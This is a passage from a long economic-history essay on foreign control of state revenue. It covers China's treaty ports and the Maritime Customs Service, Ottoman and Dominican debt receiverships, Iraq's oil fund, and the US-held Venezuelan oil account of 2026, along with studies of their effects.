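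This made the survival of the Qing government a British interest. The main threat to it was the Taiping, a religious movement that rebelled in 1850, captured Nanjing and held much of the lower Yangzi. Britain was neutral at first. In August 1860 British and French soldiers drove a Taiping army away from Shanghai while other British and French troops fought the Qing in the north. Once the Qing had accepted the new treaties, Britain helped them more openly. In 1863 it allowed an army officer, Charles Gordon, to command a Chinese force with foreign officers against the rebels. The Qing defeated the rebels the following year. Chinese armies did most of the fighting, so British help probably shortened the war rather than decided it.

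Keller and Shiue note that civil war in China, above all the Taiping rebellion, killed perhaps a thousand times as many people as the Opium Wars. That comparison counts only the direct violence of the British campaigns, not all the damage they did. Gallagher and Robinson argue that foreign pressure greatly strained Chinese society, and they see the rebellion as a sign of that strain. If they are right, some of the rebellion's deaths should count as harm from foreign pressure, though the rebellion also had many domestic causes.

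According to Gallagher and Robinson, the British government saw China's weakness as an embarrassment, not as a chance to demand more. They think this restraint benefited Britain later in the century, when other powers threatened to divide China and the Chinese government relied on British diplomatic support. But in 1898, after Germany and Russia had leased Chinese harbours, Britain leased Weihaiwei and territory next to Hong Kong.

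Britain's political success in China did not bring the sales that British manufacturers had hoped for. According to Gallagher and Robinson, Britain's efforts "did little to produce new customers" and did not stimulate Chinese exports.

### Measuring the effect on China's economy

Britain's poor sales do not show how the treaty ports affected China. Keller and Shiue (2021) try to measure that effect by comparing Chinese prefectures, the districts below the province, between 1821 and 1899. Because reliable figures for local incomes do not exist, they use interest rates, which they infer from grain prices.

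A merchant who stores grain after the harvest ties up money until he sells. The price has to rise enough to cover his storage costs and what he could have earned by lending the money instead. As a share of the price at harvest,

*price rise = interest rate (including a premium for risk) + storage cost.*

If grain costs 100 at harvest and 106 six months later, and storage costs 2, the money spent on the grain has earned 4 per cent in half a year, or about 8 per cent a year. Storage costs depend on the weather, so the study compares prefectures with similar weather.

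The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in interest rates after a prefecture received a treaty port or a foreign consulate and subtracts the change over the same years in prefectures that had neither. This removes the effect of permanent differences between the two groups. The method assumes that without the ports, rates in both groups would have changed in the same way. Rates before 1842 give this some support. They averaged 6.3 per cent in the prefectures that later received ports and 6.6 per cent in the others, a gap small enough to be chance.

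Interest rates in prefectures with a port or consulate were about 2.4 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, a difference of more than a quarter of the average rate of about 7.5 per cent. The result is almost the same without Shanghai, and similar when the comparison includes only the mostly coastal prefectures that foreigners were most likely to choose.

Keller and Shiue then estimate effects in prefectures near a port or consulate in another prefecture. The table gives these estimates in percentage points.

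| Distance | Effect of a treaty port | Effect of a consulate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 km | −2.3 | −1.4 |
| 150 to 300 km | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| 300 to 450 km | −0.8 | No clear effect |

The effect of a treaty port on interest rates 300 to 450 km away is about a tenth of the average rate. The claim that the ports influenced most of China is based on this effect, but it is much less certain than the effect at the ports themselves. In this version of the estimate, it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than economists usually prefer.

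The study suggests that law and security mattered more than foreign money. Consulates lowered interest rates more than treaty ports did, and foreign banks and firms did not lower them at all. Rates were also lower near consulates whose countries used their legal privileges most fully, for example by running prisons in China or giving litigants an effective right of appeal. This fits the story of the silk dealer and the landowners, since lenders charge less when they expect a court to make borrowers pay. But Keller and Shiue called this part of the analysis "exploratory, not causal" in an earlier version. Consulates also tended to be in places with foreign police and warships, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the courts from that of armed force.

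### Gains, losses and national humiliation

These results do not show that China as a whole gained. Interest rates across the country rose from about 6 per cent in the early years of the study to about 9.5 per cent in the last twenty years. Rates were lower near the ports than elsewhere, but a comparison between prefectures cannot detect a loss that all of them shared equally. The treaties could have caused such a loss, because the indemnities came out of the national treasury and the tariff applied to the whole country.

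A low interest rate in Shanghai does not measure how much wealth was extracted from China, because foreign shareholders could have made either large or very small profits at that rate. Measuring extraction would require figures for remitted profits, indemnities, the opium trade and the customs revenue that China might have raised if it had set its own tariff.

A later revision of the study does find one kind of harm. Keller and Shiue used a machine-learning program to identify about 24,000 protests in the more than 1,200 volumes of the Qing court's official records. Protests by secret societies, many of them hostile to the dynasty, became roughly 50% more common in prefectures within 150 km of a port or consulate. Keller and Shiue interpret this as a sign that the Qing state was losing its ability to enforce its rules. That is plausible, but a count of protests is an indirect measure of a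 government's strength, and the societies had been active before the war. The 2022 version emphasised the benefits of the foreign presence, whereas in the revision Keller and Shiue conclude that its impact was mixed.

The historian Rhoads Murphey took a different view in 1974, comparing the treaty ports to a fly on an elephant. He thought Chinese society was too large and too resistant to change for a few dozen foreign enclaves to do much good or harm. The interest-rate evidence counts against him because it suggests that the ports affected borrowing well beyond their boundaries. His view fits industry better. By 1899 China had only 356 Chinese-owned firms of the new industrial type, including shipping and trading companies, and only 13 prefectures used steam engines. Prefectures with a port or consulate had about 13 per cent more of these firms, but still had few.

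The economist Ruixue Jia finds that prefectures grew faster in population after becoming treaty ports, that former port areas did unusually well after China's market reforms began in 1978, and that they are richer today. According to Keller and Shiue, however, she rules out Western colonial institutions as the explanation. Government policy may have helped, since in the 1980s China gave special trading status to fourteen coastal cities, all of them former treaty ports or close to one. Good harbours and river connections would also have attracted Victorian consuls and modern investors. A port's prosperity today is therefore poor evidence of how consular courts affected it in 1880.

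China also opened some ports itself, and Keller and Shiue suggest that it would hardly have done so if the foreign-imposed ones had brought no gains. But the government could also have opened ports that it expected foreigners to demand, so that it kept control of the police and courts there. Voluntary opening therefore shows that Chinese officials wanted trade, but not that they wanted the terms of the treaties.

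The Chinese government's account of the period covers more than economics. In a 2021 speech, Xi Jinping said that foreign powers had reduced China to a "semi-colonial, semi-feudal society" and brought it "intense humiliation". Keller and Shiue think their findings weaken the view that the Opium War benefited only the West and did China great economic harm. The findings do undermine the first claim, but for the reasons above they are much weaker evidence about the total harm. They also don't measure the humiliation, which people can resent even if foreign control lets them borrow at a lower rate. That humiliation came from losing a war over a banned drug and then having foreigners decide what China could tax and whom it could try.

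### Recovering the tariff and the courts

China regained control of its tariff before it regained jurisdiction over foreigners. The United States recognised China's right to set its own duties in July 1928, Britain did so in December, and a new tariff took effect in February 1929. Japan did not recognise this right until May 1930. The most-favoured-nation clause had made the old system difficult to end piece by piece, since a country that gave up a privilege early might see its rivals keep it.

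Extraterritoriality lasted longer because foreign governments made its end depend on their opinion of Chinese law. Britain promised in 1902 to help China reform its legal system and to give up its privileges once the results were good enough. In 1926 an international commission reported that they still fell short. Germany and Russia had lost or given up their rights by then, but Britain and the United States kept theirs until January 1943, when China was their ally against Japan. Japanese troops had occupied Shanghai's International Settlement in December 1941, so Britain and the United States had little left to surrender there.

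## The Chinese Maritime Customs Service: foreign officers in charge of a state's revenue

The Chinese Maritime Customs Service taxed the foreign trade of the treaty ports from the 1850s to 1949. It was a department of the Chinese government, but foreigners ran it, for most of its history under a British Inspector General. Under the Qing, its officers worked out what each merchant owed, and Chinese banks collected the money. After the revolution of 1911, the Service collected the money itself and paid China's foreign creditors before it paid the government.

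### From an emergency at Shanghai to a national service

In 1853 a secret society called the Small Swords captured the Chinese city of Shanghai and drove out the customs collectors. Foreign diplomats expected the Qing to put down the rising. But Horowitz explains in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949* that they feared the treaty system would break down if nobody collected the duties in the meantime. On 29 June 1854 the taotai, the Qing official in charge of the district, met the British, American and French consuls and agreed to appoint three foreign inspectors.

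Each consul was to choose one inspector for the taotai to appoint, so Brunero, in *Britain’s Imperial Cornerstone in China*, describes the taotai's role as token. Some foreign merchants were displeased because Shanghai now applied the tariff more strictly than the other ports did.

Local Qing officials kept the system after the rising collapsed. In 1859 the Qing commissioner for foreign affairs at Shanghai appointed Horatio Nelson Lay, a former British vice consul, as Inspector General and sent him to set up similar customs houses elsewhere. Lay set up the one at Canton while British and French troops held the city. In 1861 the Zongli Yamen, the new Qing foreign office, took over the Service.

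The Yamen was unsure about the foreign-run customs service at first but soon saw its value. Provincial officials handled most of China's taxes, and Peking had trouble finding out how much they had collected. The foreign officers reported their assessments directly to the capital, which gave the central government a firmer hold on customs revenue than on its other revenue.

### Lay's dismissal

In 1862 the Qing asked Lay, who was on leave in London, to buy steam gunboats for the war against the Taiping. He hired a British naval officer, Captain Sherard Osborn, to command them. Under the agreement the two men signed in January 1863, Osborn would obey orders, even the emperor's, only if they came through Lay.

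Prince Gong, who headed the Yamen, complained that China would have spent several millions "without obtaining an atom of power". Lay was also demanding more status and threatening to collect the duties as well as assess them. He rejected the Yamen's alternative terms for the flotilla, and the Yamen dismissed him on 15 November 1863. The ships went back to Britain. The foreign powers, which might have defended him, accepted that the Qing had the right to remove him.

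Lay's deputy, Robert Hart, replaced him and held the title of Inspector General until his own death in 1911. Within two years the Yamen asked Hart to move his headquarters to Peking permanently, one of the privileges Lay had demanded. The ministers seem to have objected less to a powerful Inspector General than to Lay's disobedience.

Hart told his staff in an 1864 circular that the customs was "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service". He advised his commissioners, the foreign heads of the port customs houses, to stay in the background and avoid offending Chinese officials.

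### A payment under Hart

Suppose a British firm lands cotton cloth worth 1,000 taels at Shanghai in 1880. (A customs tael was about 37 grams of silver.) Foreign customs officers examine the cloth and assess the duty at about 5 per cent, or 50 taels. The firm pays this into a Chinese customs bank, and the foreign commissioner never handles the money. But he reports the assessment to Peking, so if the bank accounts for only 40 taels, the Yamen can ask what happened to the other ten.

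Separating assessment from collection made theft harder, because a foreign officer and a Chinese banker would have had to collude. It also left the money with the Qing. By the end of the century the customs supplied a quarter of government revenue, according to SOAS's introduction to the Service, *Chinese Maritime Customs* (2014). The Qing spent customs money on much of their modernisation programme. They also borrowed abroad against it, though sparingly, for example to help General Zuo Zongtang reconquer Xinjiang.

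The arrangement also made the Qing somewhat dependent on Hart. Everyone else in the Service reported to him, and he decided all promotions and transfers, advancing his own brother, brother-in-law and nephew. He recruited from several countries so that the Service would not look too British, but he did not train Chinese staff for its senior posts. In 1907 the Service employed 12,389 Chinese and 1,387 foreigners. Brunero finds that Chinese office staff rarely rose above clerk.

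### The customs as security for foreign debt

China's defeat by Japan in 1895 left it with an indemnity that it could pay only by borrowing. It raised £15.82 million in 1895 at 4 per cent interest, £16 million in 1896 at 5 per cent and £16 million in 1898 at 4.5 per cent, and it pledged the customs revenue as security for all three loans. The interest alone on the full principal came to about £2.15 million a year.

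In 1900 the Boxers, a popular movement against foreigners and Christians, besieged the foreign legations in Peking with the support of the Qing court, and an army from eight countries defeated them. The peace protocol of 1901 left China with a much larger debt, an indemnity of 450 million taels owed to the powers. At the exchange rate that Brunero uses for the 1920s, this was about seven times the Service's revenue for 1923, before interest. Customs revenue was again the security, after the Service had covered its own running costs. Because this revenue was not enough, the Service also took charge of nearby stations of the Native Customs, the separate Chinese administration that taxed trade carried in Chinese vessels.

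The officers' daily work changed little. The Yamen had used their accurate assessments to learn what its own officials ought to have received. Bondholders in London, Paris and Berlin could now also use them to judge how much their security was worth, which gave their governments a reason to care who ran the Service. The British minister in Peking obtained a promise that the next Inspector General would be British, and named the candidates he preferred.

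The Qing could still resist. In 1906 they moved the Service from the foreign ministry to a new Bureau of Revenue to reduce its influence. Foreign diplomats protested, but the government held firm and Hart kept quiet.

### The same payment after 1911

The revolution began in October 1911, less than a month after Hart's death. Many customs houses were in provinces that had declared independence, so it was unclear whether the rebels or Peking would receive their revenue, and whether creditors would be paid. Francis Aglen, Hart's successor, agreed with the foreign representatives and a desperate Peking government that the Service would remain united, collect the duties and hold them for the repayment of foreign debt.

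If the same British firm lands the same cloth in 1913, the officers still assess 50 taels, but the firm's money now goes to the commissioner. He deducts the approved costs of his customs house and sends the rest to the Inspector General's account in Shanghai. The larger ports did this every week, so money did not accumulate where a local general could seize it. Aglen kept the funds in a British, a German and a Russian bank. War and revolution ended the German and Russian banks' role, and the British one, the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank, became the sole custodian.

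Aglen used this account to pay the instalments on the foreign loans and indemnities. Peking received any surplus, but sometimes needed foreign approval to spend it. In one dispute over money that Canton had claimed, the foreign ministers accepted Peking's proposal for dividing about 2.5 million taels. Of this, 700,000 taels went to Chinese legations abroad, 420,000 to river works at Canton and 200,000 to fighting plague. The rest, about 47 per cent, went to service a domestic loan.

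Aglen also made the Service useful to whoever governed in Peking. He helped to finance the first president, Yuan Shikai, and a tribute from within the Service, reproduced by China Families, credits him with laying the foundations of a national loan policy. This helped the Peking government but made it more dependent on Aglen, who controlled the account.

### Whose service it was

In a 1922 account not written for the public, Aglen, who was well placed to know, described how the Service had changed. It had begun as a purely Chinese institution, he wrote, and the loans had then made it a foreign interest as well. When central authority collapsed, it became an "imperium in imperio", a sovereign power within the state, "resting in the last resort not on the Government but on the foreign powers".

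The American historian John King Fairbank offered a friendlier description. He called the treaty-port system "synarchy", or joint rule, and treated the customs as its most striking example. China had given foreigners a share in government before, so he saw the arrangement as partly a compromise that the Qing court could recognise. His description fits the years when the Yamen dismissed Lay and gave Hart confidential diplomatic errands. But Fairbank thought synarchy broke down with the Republic, and Brunero criticises historians who apply the idea to the Service's whole history.

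Robert Bickers places the Service within Britain's informal empire in China. Brunero also treats it as an imperial institution, and quotes Frederick Maze, a later Inspector General, who called it an "unofficial outpost of British Empire". Her main subject is the British view of the Service, and her sources are in English. These sources are good evidence of what the Service's leaders thought they were doing, but weaker evidence of what Chinese governments gained from employing them. Hans van de Ven's *Breaking with the Past* (2014) gives more weight to the Service as one of the origins of modern government in China.

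In Horowitz's view, the Service changed from a useful department of the Qing state under Hart to a debt collector for foreign financial interests under Aglen. He also warns that Hart's reputation as China's great friend owes something to Maze, Hart's nephew. Bickers found that Maze supported historians who promoted this image, and that he removed material from his own archives to fit it. The 1864 circular is still good evidence of what Hart told his staff, but the later histories that built his reputation on it should be read with more caution.

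Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the power to appoint the Inspector General with the power to spend the revenue. Chinese governments kept most of their power over the appointment, dismissing Lay in 1863 and Aglen in 1927, but lost the power to spend the revenue in 1911. After that, a government in Peking that wanted to stop paying its foreign creditors would have had to take the money from its own customs service, with foreign warships nearby. It could not realistically refuse to pay, so the revenue fell under informal control even though the department remained legally Chinese.

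### Long-run effects near the old customs stations

To help pay the Boxer indemnity, from 1902 each of the Service's customs houses took over the Native Customs stations within 50 *li* (about 25 kilometres), while stations further away stayed under Chinese management. The Service introduced written rules and bookkeeping at the stations it took over and tried to stop bribery. At Santuao, a port in Fujian, annual revenue rose from 11,000 taels before the takeover to 80,000 in 1906. The takeover later gave economists a way to study the Service's local effects.

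Jin (2023), in *Circle of fortune*, asks whether places near these stations are richer today. The study covers 116 counties that border the sites of 21 customs houses and leaves out the treaty ports themselves. The Service took over at least one native station in 16 of these counties. Jin measures development by how bright each county looked at night in satellite images from 2000 to 2010, and estimates

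*log of night light = β × takeover + controls + neighbourhood effect + error.*

Takeover equals one if the Service took over a station in the county and zero otherwise. The controls include distance to the nearest customs house and population density in 1820. The neighbourhood effect restricts the comparison to counties around the same customs house. Jin's main estimate of β is 0.392. Since *e*^0.392 is about 1.48, counties where the Service took over a station are about 48 per cent brighter than otherwise similar ones.

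Because the affected counties might already have been better placed for trade, Jin uses a second method based on the 25-kilometre rule. The Service was more likely to take over a station in a county if more of the county's area fell inside the circle around a customs house. Senior Chinese officials had chosen the radius, and they had little reason to hand over their best stations. This method gives an estimate of 1.129, which would make the affected counties about three times as bright. The estimate falls to 0.632, or about 88 per cent brighter, when Jin first matches counties with similar characteristics.

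All three estimates have the same sign, but they differ too much to establish the size of the effect. Jin could not locate every native station that remained under Chinese control, so the comparison group includes counties that never had a customs station, perhaps because little trade passed through them. Jin also draws similar circles around customs houses that took over no native stations and finds no clear link with brightness. This result is reassuring, but the test covers only 82 counties and is too imprecise to rule out a link as strong as the one in the main sample.

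Jin's explanation is that the Service taught local people to expect honest officials. Surveys from the early 2000s give this some support, as firms in the affected counties reported less need for informal payments to bank staff. But the native stations closed in 1931, so this expectation would have had to survive war, revolution and decades of a planned economy. Even if it did, the study measures the lasting effects of better administration, not the cost of the indemnity that the extra revenue helped to pay.

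### Sun, Aglen and the Nationalists

The surplus went to the government in Peking, which the foreign powers recognised even though it had little control over the provinces by the 1920s. In Canton, Sun Yat-sen was building a rival government and the Nationalist party's army, and he wanted a share of the revenue. Foreign diplomats had turned down earlier claims from Canton, according to telegrams of 1918 to 1921 listed in the US State Department's *Refusal by the diplomatic corps to recognize the claims*. In 1923 Sun threatened to take over the Canton customs. Several powers sent warships to defend the customs, and the Service carried on as before.

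Sun's successors at Canton introduced new taxes on trade in 1926, and the foreign consuls there thought the Service might as well collect them. In November Macleay (1926), the British minister in Peking, reported that his American colleague wanted to send a refusal on the grounds that the taxes were illegal. The diplomats were defending the treaty tariff, but their position also kept the Service from reaching an agreement with the government that was about to win the civil war.

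Peking was short of money too, and ordered Aglen to collect additional duties of its own. He refused, and early in 1927 it dismissed him. The foreign ministers jointly protested that Aglen could not have enforced the duties over Japan's objections without seizing ships and cargoes, and that trying would have wrecked the customs in the south. The dismissal stood, which showed that even one of the weakest governments China had had could remove an Inspector General who had held the revenue for sixteen years.

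The Nationalists controlled most of China by 1929 and chose the next Inspector General themselves. They picked Maze, who had got on well with their officials in Shanghai. They passed over Arthur Edwardes, whom the Foreign Office wanted, and a Japanese candidate whom Tokyo was pressing on them. British diplomats urged Maze to withdraw, but he refused, and some of the British in China shunned him for it.

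Maze promoted Chinese officers to senior posts and worked closely with T. V. Soong, the finance minister, but foreign creditors still got their money. Where a local commander controlled a port, Maze was willing to pay the foreign debts first and give the commander the remainder. Sun had demanded a similar local share.

China regained control of its tariff in 1929, which made the Service far more valuable to the new government. Brunero gives these figures, in millions of Chinese dollars.

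| Year | Import duty | Total customs revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 50.6 | 98.9 |
| 1928 | 72.5 | 128.3 |
| 1929 | 167.1 | 238.1 |
| 1930 | 211.6 | 281.4 |
| 1931 | 314.7 | 385.0 |

Import duty more than doubled in the first year, which suggests that the old treaty limit had cost China a great deal. The later increases are harder to interpret, because the price of silver was falling and in 1931 the government added new duties. From 1929 to 1934 the customs brought in between 41 and 54 per cent of the government's receipts, including borrowing. The Nationalists also pledged this revenue to domestic lenders, and between 1928 and 1933 they authorised more than two billion dollars of loans against it, more than the Service collected in those six years.

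## Debt commissions, customs receiverships and the Venezuelan oil account of 2026

Foreigners already ran China's customs service when the Qing pledged customs revenue to bondholders. In the Ottoman Empire and the Dominican Republic, foreign collectors arrived because the governments had stopped paying their debts. The creditors' delegates ran the Ottoman debt commission, while officials appointed by the American president ran the Dominican customs receivership.

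In both cases, the creditors agreed to reduce the debt in return for a pledge of particular revenues, such as customs duties. Foreigners collected those revenues, so the money reached the creditors before the finance minister could spend it. A decree or treaty set the order of payment, usually collection costs first, then the creditors, then the local treasury. The government could still send soldiers to take the revenue back, but foreign powers might then send warships and lenders might refuse new loans.

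Customs duties suited this purpose especially well because most imports passed through a few ports. A receiver needed to control only a handful of buildings, whereas a land tax would have required collectors in every village.

### The Ottoman Public Debt Administration

The Ottoman government first borrowed abroad in 1854, to pay for the Crimean War. It cut its interest payments in 1875 and stopped them the next year. In December 1881 it settled with its creditors in the Decree of Muharrem, which reduced the debt by roughly half and handed several revenues to a new Public Debt Administration. These were the salt and tobacco monopolies, stamp duty, taxes on spirits and fishing, and a tithe on silk in some districts. The Administration soon leased the tobacco monopoly to a private company, the Régie.

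A council of seven ran the Administration. Most of its members represented bondholders in Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and the Ottoman Empire, and one represented local bankers with a prior claim. Shortly before the First World War the Administration employed nearly 9,000 people, more than the Ottoman finance ministry. Most of them were Ottoman subjects.

The council had a reason to make the taxed industries grow. It fought the disease that was killing Ottoman silkworms, trained silk growers at Bursa and found buyers for Ottoman salt in India. A new agreement in 1903 gave the government three-quarters of any revenue above a set amount, so the government also gained when the Administration collected more.

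Borrowing became much cheaper. On some loans of the early 1870s the government had paid more than 10 per cent a year, allowing for the low price at which it sold the bonds. After 1881 it usually paid around 5 per cent. Interest rates were falling across Europe, but not by nearly enough to explain this drop. The debt reduction must also have helped, since a government that owes half as much is less likely to default, and its effect is hard to separate from that of foreign collection.

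Coşkun Tunçer compares the Ottoman Empire with Egypt, Greece and Serbia in *Sovereign Debt and International Financial Control* (2015). He finds that foreign control could restore a defaulter's credit, but the result depended on how much authority the creditors had and how far the local government cooperated. The sultan could borrow at a lower interest rate partly because he had given up revenues such as the salt tax and could no longer easily spend them on anything other than the debt.

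### The Roosevelt Corollary and the Dominican customs

In December 1902 British, German and Italian warships blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts and claims. Venezuela gave way and set aside 30 per cent of the customs receipts at two of its ports for foreign claimants. An arbitration court at The Hague ruled in 1904 that the three blockading powers had to be paid first, which gave other creditors a reason to send warships too.

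President Theodore Roosevelt did not want European fleets collecting debts near the future Panama Canal. In December 1904 he told Congress that "chronic wrongdoing" in the Western Hemisphere might force the United States to exercise an "international police power". This became known as the Roosevelt Corollary to the Monroe Doctrine. The doctrine had warned European powers not to intervene in the Americas, and Roosevelt now also offered to do the policing that European creditors wanted.

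Roosevelt first did so in the Dominican Republic, which owed more than $30 million, much of it to Europeans. He had no wish to govern the country, and wrote that he had about the same desire to annex it "as a gorged boa constrictor might have to swallow a porcupine wrong-end-to".

An American collector took charge of Dominican customs in April 1905. The US Senate had not approved the arrangement, so Roosevelt began it on his own authority. The collector gave 45 per cent of the receipts to the Dominican government. He covered his costs from the other 55 per cent and put the rest in a New York bank for the creditors.

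A treaty replaced this division in 1907, after the creditors had agreed to accept about $17 million for their claims. The Dominican government issued $20 million of new bonds at 5 per cent, which the American receiver serviced from customs revenue. The treaty let him first spend up to 5 per cent of collections on running the receivership. He then had to pay $100,000 a month towards the bonds and give the rest to the Dominican government, except that half of any collections above $3 million a year went to repaying the bonds early.

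If the receiver collected $4 million in a year, he could keep up to $200,000 for costs. Bond payments took $1.2 million and early repayment another $500,000, which left the government $2.1 million. The government could not change its import duties or increase its debt without American consent, and the treaty entitled the United States to protect the receiver.

The receiver could also stop paying the government. In 1916, after years of Dominican political violence, American marines landed and Washington demanded control over the country's finances and armed forces. A new Dominican president refused, and the receiver withheld his government's share of the revenue. This seriously weakened the government, but the president still didn't agree to Washington's demands. In November the United States declared a military government, which ruled the country until 1924.

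### Higher bond prices without higher revenue

In *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary* (2005), Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier find that the average price of government bonds from countries in the American sphere of influence rose by 74 per cent in response to Roosevelt's announcement of his policy and the actions that made it credible. Most of these countries had no American collector at the time, so much of the gain must have come from the threat of intervention.

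Roosevelt claimed that the receivership had helped the Dominicans too, telling Congress in 1905 that their government was getting more from 45 per cent of the customs than it had previously got from all of them. But customs revenue also rises when trade grows. *Can Europe Run Greece?* (2017), by Noel Maurer and Leticia Arroyo Abad, examines eight cases between 1904 and 1931 in which American officials took over the management of a Latin American government's finances. After allowing for the volume and terms of trade, Maurer and Arroyo Abad found that revenue fell under the receiverships.

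They also set out a model in which honest managers at the top fail to raise revenue. This might happen because an American receiver still needed local clerks and inspectors, who knew far more than he did about the merchants. The government also had less reason to help him catch smugglers, since it received only what the creditors left.

The two findings are compatible because bond prices depend on what creditors expect to receive, whereas Maurer and Arroyo Abad measured what the state collected. Roughly,

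*bond price = expected yearly payment ÷ return that investors require.*

Suppose a government collects $2 million a year and owes its creditors $1 million of it, but pays them only one year in four. The creditors receive an average of $250,000 a year. A receiver then takes over, and revenue falls to $1.8 million, but he pays the creditors half of it every year. They now expect $900,000 a year, so at the same required return their bonds are worth 3.6 times as much. The average amount the government keeps falls from $1.75 million a year to $900,000.

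This example leaves out the debt reduction and cheaper loans that often came with a receivership, both of which helped the debtor. Mitchener and Weidenmier also credit Roosevelt's policy with reducing conflict in the region and increasing its exports. A country could therefore gain even if its customs houses collected no more than before. But the 74 per cent rise in bond prices does not measure that gain, because much of the rise could have come from moving money from taxpayers to bondholders.

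### Iraq's oil money in New York

A foreign power can also control revenue by holding the money after someone else has collected it. After the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, the UN Security Council directed the country's oil export earnings into the Development Fund for Iraq, an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Five per cent went to a UN fund for the victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The American-led occupation authority decided how to spend the rest until June 2004. The American inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction later found that the authority had not properly accounted for about $8.8 billion it passed to Iraqi ministries.

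Iraqi governments have decided how to spend the money since then. They kept it in New York, at first partly because an American order protected it there from Iraq's creditors. The UN arrangement ended in 2011, but Iraq kept using an account at the New York Fed for its oil receipts.

In January 2020 the Iraqi parliament voted to expel foreign troops after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US government warned Iraq it could lose access to its account if it made the troops leave. This warning is much stronger evidence of political control than anything in Argentina's dealings with London, because the dispute had nothing to do with a debt. The troops stayed, though the Iraqi government had other reasons for not forcing them out.

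### The Venezuela Custody Account

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. The United States took control of the country's oil exports but left the police, courts and ministries to her government. The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* records that some members of Congress praised the administration for pressing her to cut ties with adversaries of the United States and follow American guidance in opening the economy.

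President Donald Trump signed an order on 9 January to protect the oil money. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14373* (2026), this money belongs to the Venezuelan government, and the United States holds it "solely in a custodial and governmental capacity". But the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, decides which "public, governmental, or diplomatic purposes" it is used for, and the Treasury must follow his instructions on payments. The White House described the aim as preserving the funds "to advance U.S. foreign policy objectives" in *President Donald J. Trump Safeguards Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (2026).

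The order also bars Venezuela's many creditors from seizing the money, whereas the Dominican receivership existed largely to pay creditors.

The money first went to an account in Qatar because, Rubio said, creditors would immediately have seized any funds that touched an American bank (Latin Times). By early February, an American official told BusinessWorld (2026), Venezuela had received all $500 million from the first sale, for use "at the discretion of the US government". By then the account had moved to Citibank in New York, according to Infobae's *EE. UU. captó 12 millardos de dólares de ingresos petroleros de Venezuela* (2026), a *New York Times* article in Spanish. On 27 February the energy secretary, Chris Wright, confirmed that the proceeds were going directly to accounts handled by the Treasury (Reuters, *Venezuela oil sale proceeds now routed to US Treasury*, 2026).

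A company that buys Venezuelan oil must ask the State Department for the account details and name every party to the contract, according to *Where can I find the account information to make authorized payments*, guidance from the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC). The consultancy APCO says foreign oil companies working in Venezuela must also pay their taxes and royalties through the American-controlled account.

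To withdraw money, Venezuela's central bank sends the State Department a request specifying how it will use the funds. If the State Department approves, the Treasury pays. The accounting firm KPMG reviews transactions and checks the recipients, as Caracol Radio explains in *Estados Unidos reporta desembolsos por US$12.110 millones de recursos venezolanos* (2026). The State Department hired KPMG in April without competitive bidding, according to the department's notice *Advisory and Operational Support for Venezuela Natural Resource Revenue Transparency* (2026).

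The central bank then auctions most of the dollars. Companies and individuals bid through Venezuelan commercial banks and pay in bolívars, the national currency. The sales support the bolívar's value and give the state bolívars it can spend on salaries.

### What KPMG reported

KPMG's report, which the State Department published on 12 November, covers 3 January to 30 September. In that period the account received $12.26 billion and paid out $12.11 billion, or almost 99 per cent, and it held $168.6 million at the end of September (Lee and Goodman, 2026, *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela*). Oil and gas brought in more than $12.1 billion, gold $108 million, fertiliser $24.6 million and other minerals $22 million (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *US handled $12 billion of Venezuela’s oil revenues, report says*).

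About $11.7 billion went to the currency auctions. Another $133 million went directly to suppliers and creditors, including nearly $24 million for dialysis and coal-mining equipment, $8.7 million for vaccine debts and $5 million for a Miami law firm. *EEUU entrega a Venezuela más de $12.200 millones*, in Diario Las Américas, reported that 35.75 per cent of the money went on food and consumer goods, 23 per cent on administrative services, 12.5 per cent on agriculture and 5.68 per cent on public health and medicine. The newspaper also wrote that most of the money had bought food and medicine, but in its breakdown those categories, including consumer goods, total about 41 per cent.

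KPMG's figures show that very little remained in the account by the end of September, which answers some earlier suspicions. In July the *Financial Times* had estimated that the United States had collected at least $13 billion, and Common Dreams quoted the Venezuelan economist Francisco Rodríguez asking what had happened to the $7 billion that officials had not yet authorised for release. The *Times* article also notes that Chevron and a local producer sell at least part of their oil under different financial arrangements, so an estimate based on total exports could easily exceed what the account received.

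### Secrecy and the final recipients

The administration released this information slowly. House Oversight Democrats (2026) complained in August that the State Department had claimed to be "acting solely as a custodian" without accounting for how much was spent on each purpose. The Treasury had told them in April that it released money only after Venezuela had promised to use it for approved purposes, such as public salaries, medical supplies and energy infrastructure. In a second letter, they argued that this was not an accounting either. The Council on Foreign Relations made a similar complaint about the money that passed through Qatar.

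Caracas Chronicles' *The Multi-Billion Dollar Black Box the US and Delcy Refuse to Open* (2026) reports that a State Department official promised quarterly audits in April. But KPMG's November report is not a formal audit. KPMG says it helps the State Department run the account, so it is not an independent judge of the department's management. The public version leaves out the names of the 20 companies that bought the oil and gold. The *Times*, which saw the full report, found that two commodity traders, Trafigura and Vitol, had supplied 61 per cent of the deposits.

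It is still unclear who finally received the auctioned dollars. Earlier reporting by the *Times* suggests that a few large Venezuelan food and consumer-goods companies got much of the money, while smaller firms struggled to buy any. Staff at Citibank and the digital bank Erebor, which were handling transfers, worried that some recipients might be shell companies, and in some cases the banks refused to pay until they had further assurances. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why are Warren, Wyden and Waters investigating Venezuela transfers involving U.S. banks?* relays this from the *Times*, along with the Treasury's denial that it told banks to ignore their legal duties.

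The Democrats won control of Congress in November. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden have asked several banks and the New York Fed for their records, as Livemint reported in *Why did US Senators question JPMorgan and Citigroup about Venezuela funds?*.

### Control without extraction

A power controls a revenue when it can decide whether, when and for what purpose the money can be spent, and it extracts wealth when it keeps some of the value. The Venezuelan account clearly gives the United States control. Nearly all the money went back to Venezuela, which is good evidence against large-scale extraction through the account, but not evidence that Venezuela could spend the money as it wished.

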